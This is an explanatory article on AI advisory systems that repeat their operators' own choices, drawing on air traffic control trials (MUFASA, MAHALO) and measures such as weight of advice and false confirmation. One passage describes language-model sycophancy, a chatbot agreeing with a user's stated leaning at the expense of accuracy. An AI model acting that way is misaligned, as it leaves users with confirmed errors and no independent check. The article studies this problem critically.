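# AI advisors that repeat their users' own choices: overreliance, confirmation bias and better suggestions

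## What a matching advisor is and which errors it can cause

An advisory system recommends a decision to an operator, the person who makes the decision and is responsible for it. Researchers have built such systems for air traffic controllers and doctors, and ordinary users now ask chatbots all kinds of questions. A matching advisor is an advisory system whose suggestions reproduce the operator's own choices or leanings. Some designers want this match because air traffic controllers, for example, accept matching advice more often. In other systems, the match is unplanned.

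Take two aircraft at the same altitude on crossing tracks, which will soon pass too close to each other. In en-route airspace over the United States the required distance is ordinarily five miles, according to the FAA's *Section 5. Radar Separation*, a rule of the national aviation regulator. The controller on duty has a habit in conflicts like this one. She turns aircraft A 20 degrees to the right, so that it passes behind aircraft B with ten miles between them. A system that has learned from her record now proposes a 20-degree right turn for A. She was about to give that instruction anyway, and she accepts. A turn of 10 degrees would have left seven miles, which is still legal, and a shorter detour. (The turns and distances are invented, and will serve as the example from here on.)

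Nothing has gone wrong so far. The wide margin uses some extra fuel but leaves room in case a pilot turns late, and reasonable controllers disagree about that trade-off. But if the controller has overlooked a third aircraft, C, off to the right, her usual turn sends A towards C. If her record contains only conflicts between two aircraft, the system may well suggest the usual turn again, which gives her less reason to recheck the screen.

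In air traffic control research, Westin (2017) used the term "strategic conformance" for how closely a decision aid's apparent way of solving problems matches the operator's. The word "apparent" matters because a system can recommend the same turn a controller would choose through a calculation that has nothing in common with her reasoning. She may never find out. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes from earlier research that agreeing with an AI's conclusion can reduce people's scrutiny of its reasoning.

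Systems differ in whose habits they follow, if anyone's. Westin, Borst and colleagues, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, distinguished personal, group and optimised models. A personal model imitates one controller, and a group model imitates the average of many. An optimised model ignores controllers' habits and pursues a stated objective, such as keeping aircraft apart with the least detour. In the example, a personal model proposes 20 degrees, a group model perhaps 15, and an optimised model 10. The optimised proposal is not necessarily correct. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management*, warn that the chosen parameters can define a solution that is optimal in the abstract but less so in a particular operational situation.

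An optimised model will sometimes also propose the turn the controller would have chosen. Its agreement is some evidence that the turn is good, because the model worked out its answer without reference to her habits. When a personal model agrees with her, she learns only that she usually chooses that turn.

### How a system comes to match its user

The most direct way to build a matching advisor is to train a model on the user's past decisions. *Conformal automation for air traffic control using convolutional neural networks* describes a version in which an image-processing model learns from an individual controller's data. In a similar design by Westin and colleagues, the model receives each conflict as a picture of a display that marks the headings and speeds to avoid. Each recorded solution has a label, such as "aircraft A, 11–15 degrees" for a 15-degree right turn of aircraft A. For a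 new conflict, the model picks the label that best fits the picture. It is trained to reproduce whatever the controller did, so it does not distinguish good turns from bad ones. The method also requires a controller who solves similar conflicts in similar ways. The crudest form of matching advisor uses no model. Westin recorded controllers' solutions and later played them back as if automation had produced them.

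The operator can also set the system's parameters. Westin and colleagues suggest the separation margin as the most promising parameter to set this way, in a system that otherwise tries to optimise. Our controller would enter ten miles, and the system would search for the shortest detour that keeps that distance. It might turn B instead of A, and it would also avoid C if its search covers all the traffic. The system matches the controller only on the margin. She knows where the ten miles came from, but she might not know the source of the margin in a model that engineers trained on her record.

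A language model can repeat its user's choice without a record or a setting, because its answer depends on the text of the conversation, which often contains the user's opinion. Someone who asks "I'd turn A to the right here, wouldn't you?" has supplied an answer along with the question. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted self-diagnosis, points out that people who consult an AI about their symptoms often start from an assumption about what is wrong with them. A language model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy is called sycophancy, and it is now a research subject of its own.

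These routes copy different mistakes. A model that has learned the controller's habits repeats her habitual errors, but it would contradict her if she turned A to the left by a slip one night. An advisor matched to its user through a parameter copies only the misjudgement in that parameter. A chatbot that goes along with a stated leaning can reproduce any error the user types in, including an opinion formed a minute ago. A buyer should therefore ask how far the advisor's errors are independent of the operator's, meaning that the two do not tend to err on the same cases. An advisor that is right nine times in ten corrects nothing if it fails on exactly the cases that the operator gets wrong.

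### Acceptance, weight of advice and the case of pure agreement

The first judgement is what the operator would choose, or did choose, before seeing any advice. The final decision is what the operator does afterwards. Researchers usually study the step between them using the judge-advisor system, in which a person states a judgement, receives advice and then states a judgement again, possibly a revised one (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015, *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*). Control rooms work differently. Cocchioni and colleagues recommend that a suggestion arrive before the controller has decided how to act. This is sensible for the work but makes it harder to assess, because the assessor has to infer what the controller would have chosen from how she solved similar conflicts without help.

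Acceptance is the share of suggestions that the operator carries out. Researchers have to decide which responses count. In the simulator of Westin and colleagues, controllers could take a suggestion as given, shift the heading by a few degrees, turn the aircraft the other way or change its altitude instead, and in one version they could also reject the suggestion outright. A larger problem is that acceptance is a poor measure of influence. A perfectly matching advisor would score 100% even if the controller never looked at it and did what she has always done. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) makes the general point that if researchers count every agreement as reliance, they cannot tell people who followed the AI from people who already thought the same. Some researchers therefore count only how often people switch from their first answer to the advisor's.

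Others use the weight of advice, which records how far the operator moves from the first judgement towards the advice:

weight of advice = |final − first| / |advice − first|

Suppose the controller's first judgement is a turn of 20 degrees, an optimised model advises 10, and she settles on 16. She moved 4 of the 10 degrees towards the advice, so the weight is |16 − 20| / |10 − 20| = 4/10 = 0.4. The weight would be 0 if she had stayed at 20 and 1 if she had moved to 10.

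With absolute values, a move away from the advice looks like a move towards it, so a final turn of 24 degrees also gives 0.4. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a paper on pathologists who work with AI, therefore keeps the signs, and the same move gives −0.4. The paper also cites the benchmark that giving well-meant advice a weight of about one half is generally rational, provided that the advice is independent of one's own estimate. Advice from a matching advisor is not independent, because the advisor is designed to repeat the user's own choices.

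Suppose the personal model advises 20 degrees, the same as the controller's first judgement, and she turns the aircraft 20 degrees. The formula gives 0/0, which is undefined. If she chose 25 instead, it would give 5/0, also undefined. Near-agreement causes problems too. With advice of 19 degrees and a final turn of 18, a change of two degrees produces a weight of 2, which is off the scale. An alternative formula, which Rosbach and colleagues discuss because it always stays between 0 and 1, divides |final − first| by the sum of |final − advice| and |final − first|. It does not help when the first judgement and advice coincide, because it is undefined if she keeps her first judgement and 0.5 if she changes it by any amount.

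Researchers deal with this by leaving out cases in which the advice matches or nearly matches the person's first answer. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) excludes from its weight-of-advice figures every case in which the advice and the first forecast are less than five units apart. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024), which used yes-or-no decisions, showed participants the advice only when it contradicted them, because agreeing advice seemed redundant. Both rules are defensible for measuring how far people shift, but either would leave almost no data on a matching advisor.

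The weight of advice does not measure changes in how sure the operator is. Schultze and colleagues treat such a change as a second way of using advice, one that can occur even when the weight is zero. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* describes a best guess as a single number that summarizes a distribution, the probabilities a person gives to each possible answer. Before the suggestion, our controller might expect her turn to leave ten miles of separation, give or take three. Afterward she still expects ten, but give or take one. Her turn is the same to the degree, so a formula that uses only the turns cannot detect the change. Yet the narrower range may be why she does not check for aircraft C.

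### Following wrong advice and keeping a wrong view

Overreliance is usually defined as accepting incorrect AI advice, as in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Matching advisors need a slightly wider definition, so overreliance here means following wrong advice or being reassured by it. The textbook case is a reversal, in which faulty advice overturns a correct judgement. For example, the controller has seen C and means to turn A to the left, but she gives way when the system proposes the right turn. Rosbach and colleagues count such reversals to measure automation bias, the tendency to put automated suggestions in place of one's own vigilance.

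Confirmation bias is the habit of seeking, noticing or crediting evidence more when it supports what one already believes, and people show it with or without a machine. *What's the Difference?* draws on a review by the psychologist Raymond Nickerson, who described the bias as largely unintentional and found it in how people search for information, interpret ambiguous evidence and remember. A controller who already favours the right turn will closely examine a suggestion to turn left but accept a suggestion to turn right with little scrutiny. This is a different fault from deferring to the advisor, and it can even protect her against bad advice when that advice contradicts a sound first judgement.

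Overreliance and confirmation bias occur together in false confirmation, where an operator's error survives because the advisor makes the same error. Suppose a controller has missed C and the system proposes the turn she already had in mind. She trusts the proposal because it agrees with her. The wrong advice reassures her, and she keeps her wrong view because the advice seems to support it. Even an unbiased controller would reasonably grow more confident if she took the suggestion for an independent second opinion, and her only mistake in doing so would be about where the suggestion came from.

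Rosenbacke (2025), in *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration*, set this error beside two others in a scheme for doctors who use AI, and Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024), in *Reply to*, a response to an earlier article by Rosenbacke and co-authors, extended the scheme to every combination:

| First judgement | Advice | Operator keeps the first judgement | Operator changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
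| Right | Right | Correct decision | True confirmation error |
| Right | Wrong | Correct decision | False conflict error |
| Wrong | Right | True conflict error | Correct decision |
| Wrong | Wrong | False confirmation error | Correct decision |

Wies and colleagues drew up the table for a choice between two diagnoses, melanoma or harmless mole, where two wrong answers must be the same. Wrong instructions to aircraft can differ. The controller might steer A towards C while the advisor proposes a climb into a fourth aircraft, and neither error supports the other. For estimates on a continuous scale, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, therefore required that human and machine err in the same direction. Even then, the number of such cases is an upper limit on the harm, because some of these operators would have kept their error without advice.

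False confirmation is also the error that ordinary safeguards are most likely to miss, because no disagreement draws attention to it. *AI and XAI second opinion* discusses this error in the context of a dispute among medical ethicists. Kempt and Nagel would let an AI provide the second opinion on a diagnosis unless it differs significantly from the first doctor's view, while Jongsma and Sand want a second human opinion whether or not the AI agrees. Under Kempt and Nagel's rule, no second doctor would check a diagnosis when the first doctor and the AI make the same mistake. This matters more the more often they make the same mistakes, and a system that imitates its user repeats the user's mistakes by design.

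A matching advisor should be judged by whether it improves decisions, not just acceptance and confidence. Westin, who saw benefits in matching, cautioned that such systems can influence acceptance and trust independently of how well they perform. High acceptance and operator satisfaction therefore don't show that decisions have improved. In the aircraft case, the test is to measure the distance A keeps from all other traffic, including C, and the extra miles it flies, and to compare both with what the same controller achieves unaided. Cocchioni and colleagues similarly recommend testing personalised systems against performance targets, however consistent the controllers' habits turn out to be.

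## Deciding whether advice should match the operator: the air traffic control trials

When designers make advice match the operator, it is usually because controllers have turned down or misused automation that worked. Westin describes how controllers responded to URET (the User Request Evaluation Tool), which warned of conflicts between aircraft. They found it slow because its advice often came after they had noticed the conflict themselves, and they ended up using it to amend routes and replace their paper flight strips. In simulations of other new aids, controllers sometimes felt that they were fighting the automation over how to solve a conflict.

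Westin attributes much of this resistance to a difference in how algorithms and people solve problems. Algorithms usually look for the best solution by some stated measure, whereas people often stop at the first one that is good enough. When two aircraft will cross at right angles, the International Civil Aviation Organization's right-of-way rule requires the aircraft that has the other on its right to give way. Many controllers disregard that rule and turn either aircraft behind the other, because the pair then needs little further monitoring. Others turn both aircraft slightly to share the detour. An algorithm might choose any of these solutions, depending on how its designers weigh distance, fuel and other criteria, so controller and system can disagree without either being wrong. According to *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026), optimised solutions often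 satisfy the mathematical constraints but seem erratic or robotic to controllers, who then trust them less and find them harder to put into standard radio phrases.

Operators learn to trust a system by using it, but they may refuse to use a system they do not trust. Westin proposed matching as a way to get through this early period. Kirwan and Flynn had already weighed a similar idea for an earlier European aid built on controllers' common strategies, and Westin reproduces their list of pros and cons. In its favour, controllers would understand such advice quickly and would notice more easily when the system failed. Against it, advice copied from controllers has no advantage over them and repeats their mistakes.

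### MUFASA: advice copied from the controllers themselves

A European project called MUFASA (Multidimensional Framework for Advanced SESAR Automation, SESAR being the European Union's air traffic research programme) tested matching on the most favourable terms possible by giving controllers advice that copied their own solutions. Westin, Borst and Hilburn reported the trial early on in *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (2013), and Westin later described the full design.

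Sixteen controllers from the Shannon centre in Ireland took part. In the first week they worked by hand through two-minute scenarios, each with one planned conflict between two aircraft. The researchers had drawn up four traffic situations and rotated each one to make four versions, with new names for the exit points, so that controllers would not recognise them. Over the next two weeks the researchers turned the recorded solutions into advice. In the fourth week the same controllers faced the same conflicts, now with suggestions that they believed came from automation. Half of the suggestions replayed the controller's own solution, and the other half replayed a colleague's, which also worked but moved the other aircraft or used a different kind or direction of manoeuvre. Controllers had fifteen seconds to accept or reject each suggestion. In interviews afterwards, they said they had not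 recognised their own solutions.

They accepted 192 of the 256 matching suggestions (75.0%) and 145 of the 256 that didn't match (56.6%). (Another chapter of the dissertation gives 76.2% for the matching suggestions, but the count of 64 rejections matches the lower figure.) Their agreement ratings, on a 100-point scale, were about half a standard deviation higher for the matching suggestions, and they responded to these a second faster on average (4.9 seconds versus 5.9).

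The amount of traffic affected acceptance about as much as the match did. Controllers accepted 74.6% of suggestions in busy scenarios and 57.0% in quiet ones. Westin tentatively suggests that controllers under time pressure did not fully evaluate the advice. The gap in agreement between their own and their colleagues' solutions also shrank by nearly half in busy traffic, although this interaction was not statistically significant. If Westin is right, a high acceptance rate can be a sign that people are not fully checking the advice.

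MUFASA is good evidence that controllers prefer their own habits to a colleague's. It is weaker evidence about optimised automation, because both kinds of advice came from human controllers and nobody offered the participants a solution better than their own. The trial also could not reveal overreliance, because every suggestion solved its conflict and the researchers had told the controllers so. The researchers had also said that the advice was not necessarily optimal and encouraged the controllers to look for solutions they preferred, which may have lowered acceptance of both kinds.

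### Why controllers rejected their own solutions

The 64 rejections puzzled the researchers because the controllers were rejecting solutions they had chosen themselves a few weeks before. In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn ran a follow-up study with fourteen Swedish controllers, nine trainees and five experienced. They considered three explanations. Controllers might solve the same conflict differently at different times, they might distrust advice from a machine, or the display might not show them why a suggestion made sense.

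On the first explanation, Westin, Hilburn and Borst (2015), in *Air Traffic Controller Decision-Making Consistency and Consensus in Conflict Solution Performance*, analysed how each of the fourteen controllers solved one disguised right-angle conflict four times. Eight of the fourteen were inconsistent in which aircraft they instructed, choosing each one twice. Eight of the fourteen were consistent in the final arrangement, always having the same aircraft pass behind the other. The follow-up paper adds a third way of sorting the solutions, by whether the controller turned the first aircraft she picked behind or in front of the other. Seven always turned it behind, four always turned it in front, and three did each twice. All five experienced controllers were consistent by this third measure, though they did not agree with one another. Timing was less consistent, and for six of the fourteen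 the moment of intervention varied by 22 to 35 seconds across the four repetitions of a two-minute scenario.

How consistent a controller appears therefore depends on how the researcher describes the solution. If the controller in our example habitually turns whichever aircraft she picks behind the other, a model that records her solutions as "turn A to the right" will learn a habit she does not have, and she may well reject its advice. The researchers suggest that the MUFASA rejections occurred either because the controllers were inconsistent or because the replays were based on the wrong definition of consistency.

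To test distrust of machines, the researchers gave the five experienced controllers the same suggestions but told them that some came from a fellow controller and others from automation. The controllers accepted 19 of 20, so the experiment could not separate the effects of source and match. In questionnaires, however, they rated the supposedly human solutions as somewhat safer and more efficient, and as noticeably closer to what they would have done themselves. Two respondents agreed that they had accepted advice they disagreed with, which suggests that acceptance does not always mean approval, although the group was small.

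To test the third explanation, the nine trainees worked with two versions of the display. One showed which headings were safe at an aircraft's current speed, and the other showed this for all its possible speeds at once. The trainees found the fuller display easier to understand, but it did not change how often they accepted advice. They accepted 14 of the 18 matching suggestions (77.8%) and 12 of the 18 others (66.7%). *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2016) reports that the effect of matching was not significant. The follow-up paper nevertheless counts the result as a replication of MUFASA, but a difference of two suggestions is weak evidence for that. The result is compatible with no effect or with one of the size seen at Shannon.

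### MAHALO: personal, group and optimised advice compared

A later project, MAHALO (Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation, ATM being air traffic management), replaced the replays with models and added the comparison that MUFASA lacked. Westin and colleagues tested personal, group and optimised advice on 34 controllers. They excluded two because of errors in their records, which left 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden. The controllers averaged 21 years on the job in Italy and 16 in Sweden.

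In the first session, each controller solved 36 conflicts by hand, six scenarios repeated six times. Four to six weeks later, the controllers returned to supervise an automated agent, which handled routine traffic and suggested a new heading whenever it detected a conflict. They worked through two of the earlier scenarios nine times each, once for every combination of the three models and three levels of explanation. At the lowest level, the screen showed only a line for the advised heading. The middle level added a diagram of the headings and speeds to avoid. The highest level added a written explanation of the solution, along with how close the aircraft would come to each other.

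The researchers planned to train a personal model for each controller, but they had too little data for the learning to become stable. They instead built simpler personal models from the patterns they could find in each controller's six repeated solutions to each conflict. The group models learned from far more solutions, 720 in Italy and 1,296 in Sweden. The optimised model learned by trial and error instead.

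The results conflicted:

| Trial | Conflict | Agreement with the advice | How far controllers changed the proposed separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | First | Optimised above personal and group | Least for optimised: 0.54 nautical miles, against 1.62 for personal and 1.52 for group |
| Italy | Second | No overall difference between models | No significant difference |
| Sweden | First | Personal and optimised above group | 0.70 for personal, 1.45 for group, 2.02 for optimised, but no two models differed significantly |
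| Sweden | Second | Personal and group above optimised | Most for optimised |

In the first Italian conflict, controllers liked the optimised advice best and altered it least. In the second Swedish conflict, they rated it worst for agreement, similarity and understanding. The group advice did about as well as the personal advice in that conflict, but it did worst in the first Swedish one. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) conclude in the project's guidelines, in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, that modelling advice on the group does not increase acceptance, but these results are too mixed to support such a general conclusion.

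Westin and colleagues suggest two reasons for the conflict. First, six solutions are not much to build a personal model from, particularly since only a few controllers were consistent in which aircraft they turned, in which direction and with how much room. Second, the optimised models differed between the countries because the researchers had given them different options to choose from. In Italy the optimised advice came 20 seconds into the scenario, with a turn of about 15 degrees and a closest approach of roughly seven nautical miles. In Sweden it came after more than a minute and a half and aimed for a closest approach of about ten and a half nautical miles.

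After each suggestion, controllers rated whether the system had solved the conflict as they would have done. In the first Italian conflict, they rated the optimised advice as closer to their own way than the personal advice. The personal models had evidently failed to capture what these controllers wanted, and the optimised model had come closer by accident. Across the three conflicts where controllers agreed with one model's advice more than the other's, they also rated that advice as more like their own. On this evidence, the Italian result counts against those particular personal models more than against matching.

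The controllers gave both ratings straight after seeing the advice, so those who liked a suggestion may have decided that they would have thought of it. After all, the Swedish controllers in the earlier source experiment rated the same solutions as more like their own when they believed a human had made them. A better test would compare each suggestion with what the controller did in the first session.

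Westin and colleagues say that a controller's response to advice depends partly on how close it comes to her own preferences, above all her preferred separation. They also conclude that the study demonstrated that personalisation makes an advisory system more acceptable, but the four conflicts do not support so general a statement and fit the narrower one better. An engineer cannot assume that a model trained or built on someone's record will come close to that person's preferences.

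### When an explanation lowers acceptance

The researchers had expected fuller explanations to make advice more welcome. Instead, fuller explanations tended to make it less welcome, though the overall effect was not significant. To see why, the researchers looked only at the optimised advice and split the controllers in each country in half by the difference between their usual separation and the advice's target separation.

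The controller in our example likes to leave ten miles between aircraft. An optimised model proposes a turn of 10 degrees. If the screen shows only a line for the new heading, she sees a modest, reasonable-looking turn to the right and may accept it. If she also reads that the aircraft will pass seven miles apart, she sees that this is three miles less than she likes and widens the turn. A colleague who usually leaves seven and a half miles reads the same text and is content. The explanation moves her away from the advice and her colleague towards it because they started with different preferences.

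Several of the MAHALO results follow this pattern. With the fullest explanation in the second Italian conflict, the median controller in the nearer half left the proposed separation unchanged, while the median controller in the farther half changed it by 2.57 nautical miles. The nearer half also accepted the advice more readily. The gap between the halves was small, since controllers counted as near if their usual separation was within 1.0 nautical mile of the target and as far if it was more than 1.1 away. In the second Swedish conflict, the corresponding changes were 1.05 and 3.24 nautical miles, and both halves brought the aircraft closer together than the model had proposed.

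The same mechanism may also have been at work in the first Italian conflict. When the screen showed only the heading, the farther half agreed with the optimised advice more than the nearer half did. With the full explanation, the nearer half agreed more, although that difference was not significant. Perhaps the farther half liked the advice only when they could not see its margin.

These comparisons involve groups of only seven or nine people. If the researchers compared the halves on all seven measures, in every scenario and at every level of explanation, they made 84 comparisons, and about four would look significant by chance alone. They report eleven significant differences, so some are probably real, but no single figure deserves much weight.

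If the pattern is real, lower acceptance does not mean the explanation is faulty. Westin and colleagues argue that an explanation should help the operator decide whether a solution suits the situation, and that better understanding may not lead to more agreement. A buyer who judges explanations by their effect on acceptance would favour the screen that hides the margin, so the first requirement is to stop treating a rejection as a failure. The project's guidelines also cover when advice and explanations should appear.

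### What the trials did not measure

None of these trials shows that controllers handled traffic better with matching advice. MUFASA recorded acceptance, agreement, response time and how difficult controllers found the scenario. The simulator displayed a running performance score to keep them motivated and distract them from the planned conflict, but the researchers did not use it as an outcome. MAHALO added ratings of similarity, understanding and workload, along with the change in separation. This change measures only how far controllers departed from the advice, not whether the departure helped. A controller who widens a gap from seven miles to ten may have added useful room or a needless detour.

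Even the faster responses are ambiguous. Saving a second helps in a busy sector if the controller uses it to work on another conflict, but it doesn't help and may do harm if she saved it by not looking for aircraft C.

The trials also limited the range of solutions. MUFASA and its follow-ups kept all aircraft at one altitude, and MAHALO's models proposed only new headings. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (2025), which reviews sixteen papers, cites studies in which controllers preferred altitude changes. In the single-altitude trials, a controller who would normally have told one aircraft to climb had to pick her favourite of the remaining options, so advice that repeated her choice did not quite match her usual practice.

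Westin's argument that matching would improve performance was always indirect. He thought operators would get more out of a system they were willing to use, but he did not expect matching solutions to be better than the operator's own. His argument can hold for an advisor that also warns of conflicts the operator has missed, or sometimes proposes something better. A pure imitator can save her time and effort but offers little else. Westin and his co-authors conceded in the follow-up paper that strategic conformance implies nothing about the quality of decisions. Cocchioni and colleagues warn that models which mimic an individual controller could make the air traffic control system suboptimal. They therefore advise testing such systems against performance targets, and add that full matching should not be the main objective.

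*Evaluation of a Decision Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support* reports an experiment on a simplified air traffic control task, in which a system offered advice only after a controller had made too many decisions that complicated her own traffic. The paper reports a gain in efficiency, which is a suitable measure because it captures an outcome that acceptance of the advice does not. The system is close to the reverse of a matching advisor, since it steps in when the operator's own choices are going badly.

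Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, used a more demanding method. They adapted the basic training course for human controllers at NATS, the British air traffic service, to assess AI agents that direct simulated traffic by themselves. An instructor watches three half-hour runs and grades each on safety, controlling, planning and coordination. A certified assessor then reads the reports together and decides whether the agent passes. The safety grade covers more than the minimum distance between aircraft, because the course teaches controllers to arrange traffic so that it would stay safe even if they issued no further instructions. To find out how consistently instructors grade, the researchers also had at least seven of them independently assess the same 19 scenarios, some with human trainees and others with AI agents.

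This method doesn't depend on whether anyone likes the agent's style. The same instructors could grade controllers working with a matching advisor, an optimised advisor or no advisor, without knowing which was which. An assessor would then learn whether the 10-degree or the 20-degree turn led to better traffic over half an hour, including what happened to C.

### Controller trials since 2025

Matching advice remains a research subject, and the reasoning behind MUFASA is still current. Carvell and colleagues note that current tools identify possible conflicts and predict flight paths, but do not suggest what to do about them. The European project JARVIS is developing an assistant that would. ENAC's *JARVIS* (2025), a notice from the French civil aviation university, describes the assistant as using historical data to mimic human reasoning. Its aims include better understanding and acceptance.

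The validation trial is better designed than earlier trials to show whether advice is useful. According to Unmanned Airspace's *SESAR JU JARVIS tests AI for conflict resolution with new airspace entrants*, eight en-route controllers, each with more than ten years' experience, separated traffic under three conditions over three days. In one condition they had only a tool that detected conflicts. In the other two they also had suggestions, which came from a model trained on real controllers' decisions in one and were based on expert judgement in the other. The first condition provides the baseline that earlier trials lacked, so advice can be compared with no advice in the same period and with the same tool. ENAC (2025) dates the session to 24–28 March 2025. SESAR told Unmanned Airspace that it was too early to give even provisional outcomes, so the trial is not yet evidence for or against matching.

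Another European project, AWARE, pursues the same goal without learning from individual controllers. *Insights into Conflict Detection and Resolution Integration in AI-Enhanced Air Traffic Control* (Pérez-Castán, Albalá Pedrera and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that must be consistent with the way controllers work and that emulates experts' procedure for choosing manoeuvres. The tool then tests each manoeuvre against the other aircraft in the sector, and repeats the test with delays of 15 and 30 seconds in case the controller or pilot is slow to act. In our example, such a tool might begin with the right turn that an expert would typically try, but its test would show that the turn leads towards C. An advisor can therefore work like a controller and still check for the errors controllers make. It would take a trial like the one at ENAC to find out whether controllers then handle traffic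 better.

### When matching is reasonable

Matching makes most sense where competent operators would still disagree after seeing all the facts, and where their different solutions would work about equally well. In a simple crossing of two aircraft, it may hardly matter which passes behind the other. Westin argues that when there is no objective standard for the best solution, the operator is the best judge of quality. Contradicting her then wastes time and goodwill without improving the outcome. Westin and colleagues extend the argument to urgent work, where performance depends heavily on whether the operator can cope with the workload. A controller with a minute to act should not have to spend it weighing her own solution against an equally good one.

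The MUFASA results suggest, however, that controllers examine advice less closely in busy traffic. If so, matching saves the most effort when an operator is least likely to notice that she and the advisor have overlooked the same thing. An assessor should test a matching advisor under heavy load and include some cases in which the operator's usual solution is wrong.

Operators must also have stable habits to match, and those habits must differ, or one model would serve them all. Checking this takes many recorded decisions. The 2025 survey reports that Guleria and colleagues recorded more than 570 conflict scenarios to model just two controllers, and that the models predicted only heading changes. These two controllers also show how needs can differ. The more consistent one accepted the other's solution only when it looked identical to his or her own. The other, who had less radar experience,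 sometimes adopted the colleague's solution because it seemed more efficient. Two people are too few to establish a rule, but it would be a pity to build an advisor that locks in a trainee's habits while the trainee is still willing to change them.

Where a clear best answer exists, the advisor should give it. Once C appears on the right of the screen, the advisor should no longer follow the controller's preference for right turns. Westin and colleagues see little reason to personalise when the objectives are unambiguous or the operators already agree. Cocchioni and colleagues would seek the safest and most efficient solution where it can be defined, and use individual preferences when the optimum is ambiguous or when acceptance and trust are critical. That last condition needs scrutiny because a vendor can always claim that acceptance is critical.

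Teamwork is another reason to limit personalisation. Controllers often work in pairs and hand traffic over to one another, and Westin notes that training deliberately harmonises their methods so that each can follow the other's work. An advisor that encourages each controller's personal style works against this. Personalisation also complicates certification, according to *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control*, because a regulator has to approve a system that behaves differently for each user. If the system keeps learning, someone has to keep checking that it has not picked up undesirable behaviour. The survey adds that researchers have paid little attention to over-trust in air traffic advice, although a system designed for high acceptance could persuade controllers to make bad decisions.

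Some parts of a suggestion should match the operator's own choice and others should not. Controllers differ over the separation margin, but none prefers to overlook an aircraft. MAHALO's researchers propose blending personal and optimised advice for much the same reason. Before deciding what to match, a buyer can ask experienced assessors to compare the operators' usual solutions with the alternatives, without telling them which is which. If the assessors rate them about equally, matching does not reduce quality and may make the work easier. If they consistently prefer an alternative, the usual solution is a habit that the advisor should help the operator improve.

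## Estimating how much a matching advisor can improve decisions

Before anyone builds a matching advisor, a buyer can calculate the most it could improve an operator's decisions. The calculation uses her habitual bias, b, which is the distance between her usual choice and the best one, and her random inconsistency, s, which is the standard deviation of her choices when she meets the same situation repeatedly.

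Suppose experienced assessors agree that eight miles is the right margin for the crossing in our example. The controller leaves ten miles on average, so b is 2 nautical miles of unneeded margin. Some days she leaves more than ten and some days less, and s is 1.5. (These figures are invented too.) Her error on a given day is 2 + e, where e is that day's random deviation, and its square is 4 + 4e + e². Over many days 4e averages zero and e² averages 1.5², so

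mean squared error = b² + s² = 4 + 2.25 = 6.25

The same sum gives the error for each way she might use an advisor:

| What the controller does | Bias squared | Random part | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides alone | 2² = 4 | 1.5² = 2.25 | 6.25 |
| Accepts an exact copy of today's choice | 4 | 2.25 | 6.25 |
| Averages today's choice with an independent replay of an earlier one | 4 | 2.25/2 = 1.125 | 5.125 |
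| Follows a steady model of her habit | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Averages equally with an unbiased, independent advisor (s = 1) | (2/2)² = 1 | (2.25 + 1)/4 = 0.81 | 1.81 |
| Follows that advisor fully | 0 | 1² = 1 | 1 |

An advisor that exactly copies her current choice, such as a chatbot that goes along with the turn she has just typed in, changes nothing. The replay is a choice she made in the same situation weeks ago, like the matching suggestions in MUFASA. It has the same bias as today's choice but an independent random deviation, so averaging the two choices halves the variance. If she accepted the replay outright, the error would be 6.25 again, because her old choices were as erratic as her new ones. The steady model always proposes ten miles, which removes the variation but keeps the two unneeded miles. The unbiased advisor's suggestions vary by a mile but are right on average, so averaging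 them with her own choices cuts her bias to one mile.

Imitation can therefore remove at most s², which is 36% of the error here, and leaves b² unchanged. She gets the full reduction only if she follows the steady model when it disagrees with her. If she accepts its advice only when it matches what she already had in mind, the error stays at 6.25. If she moves halfway towards its advice each time, the error falls to 4 + 0.75², or 4.56.

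To estimate b and s, an assessor can give each controller the same disguised conflict several times without advice, as in the Swedish consistency study. The spread of the controller's solutions gives s. The distance from their average to the assessors' answer gives b, but the average of four solutions still includes some chance variation, so the assessor should subtract s²/4 from the squared distance. The assessor needs more than one conflict, because a habit that causes a two-mile error in a simple crossing may cause a far larger one when a third aircraft is near. Over a realistic mix of traffic, b² is the average of these squared habitual errors. Squared error is the same for a margin two miles too narrow as for one two miles too wide, although a real safety assessment would count the narrow margin as worse.

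### Models that beat the expert they copy

Psychologists found decades ago that a model of an expert's judgements can outperform the expert. In this method, called judgemental bootstrapping, a researcher records the expert's judgements and fits an equation that predicts them from the information the expert had, without using the right answers. The researcher then uses the equation in place of the expert.

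Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested whether equations that copy clinical psychologists' judgments can be more accurate than the psychologists themselves. Each of 29 psychologists had rated 861 psychiatric patients from neurotic to psychotic, using the 11 scores of a standard personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted an equation that predicted their ratings from the scores, then compared both the ratings and the predictions with the patients' actual diagnoses. The typical psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), and the typical equation's predictions correlated 0.31. The equation was more accurate than the psychologist it copied in 86% of cases. When Goldberg fitted the equations on a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, this figure was 72%.

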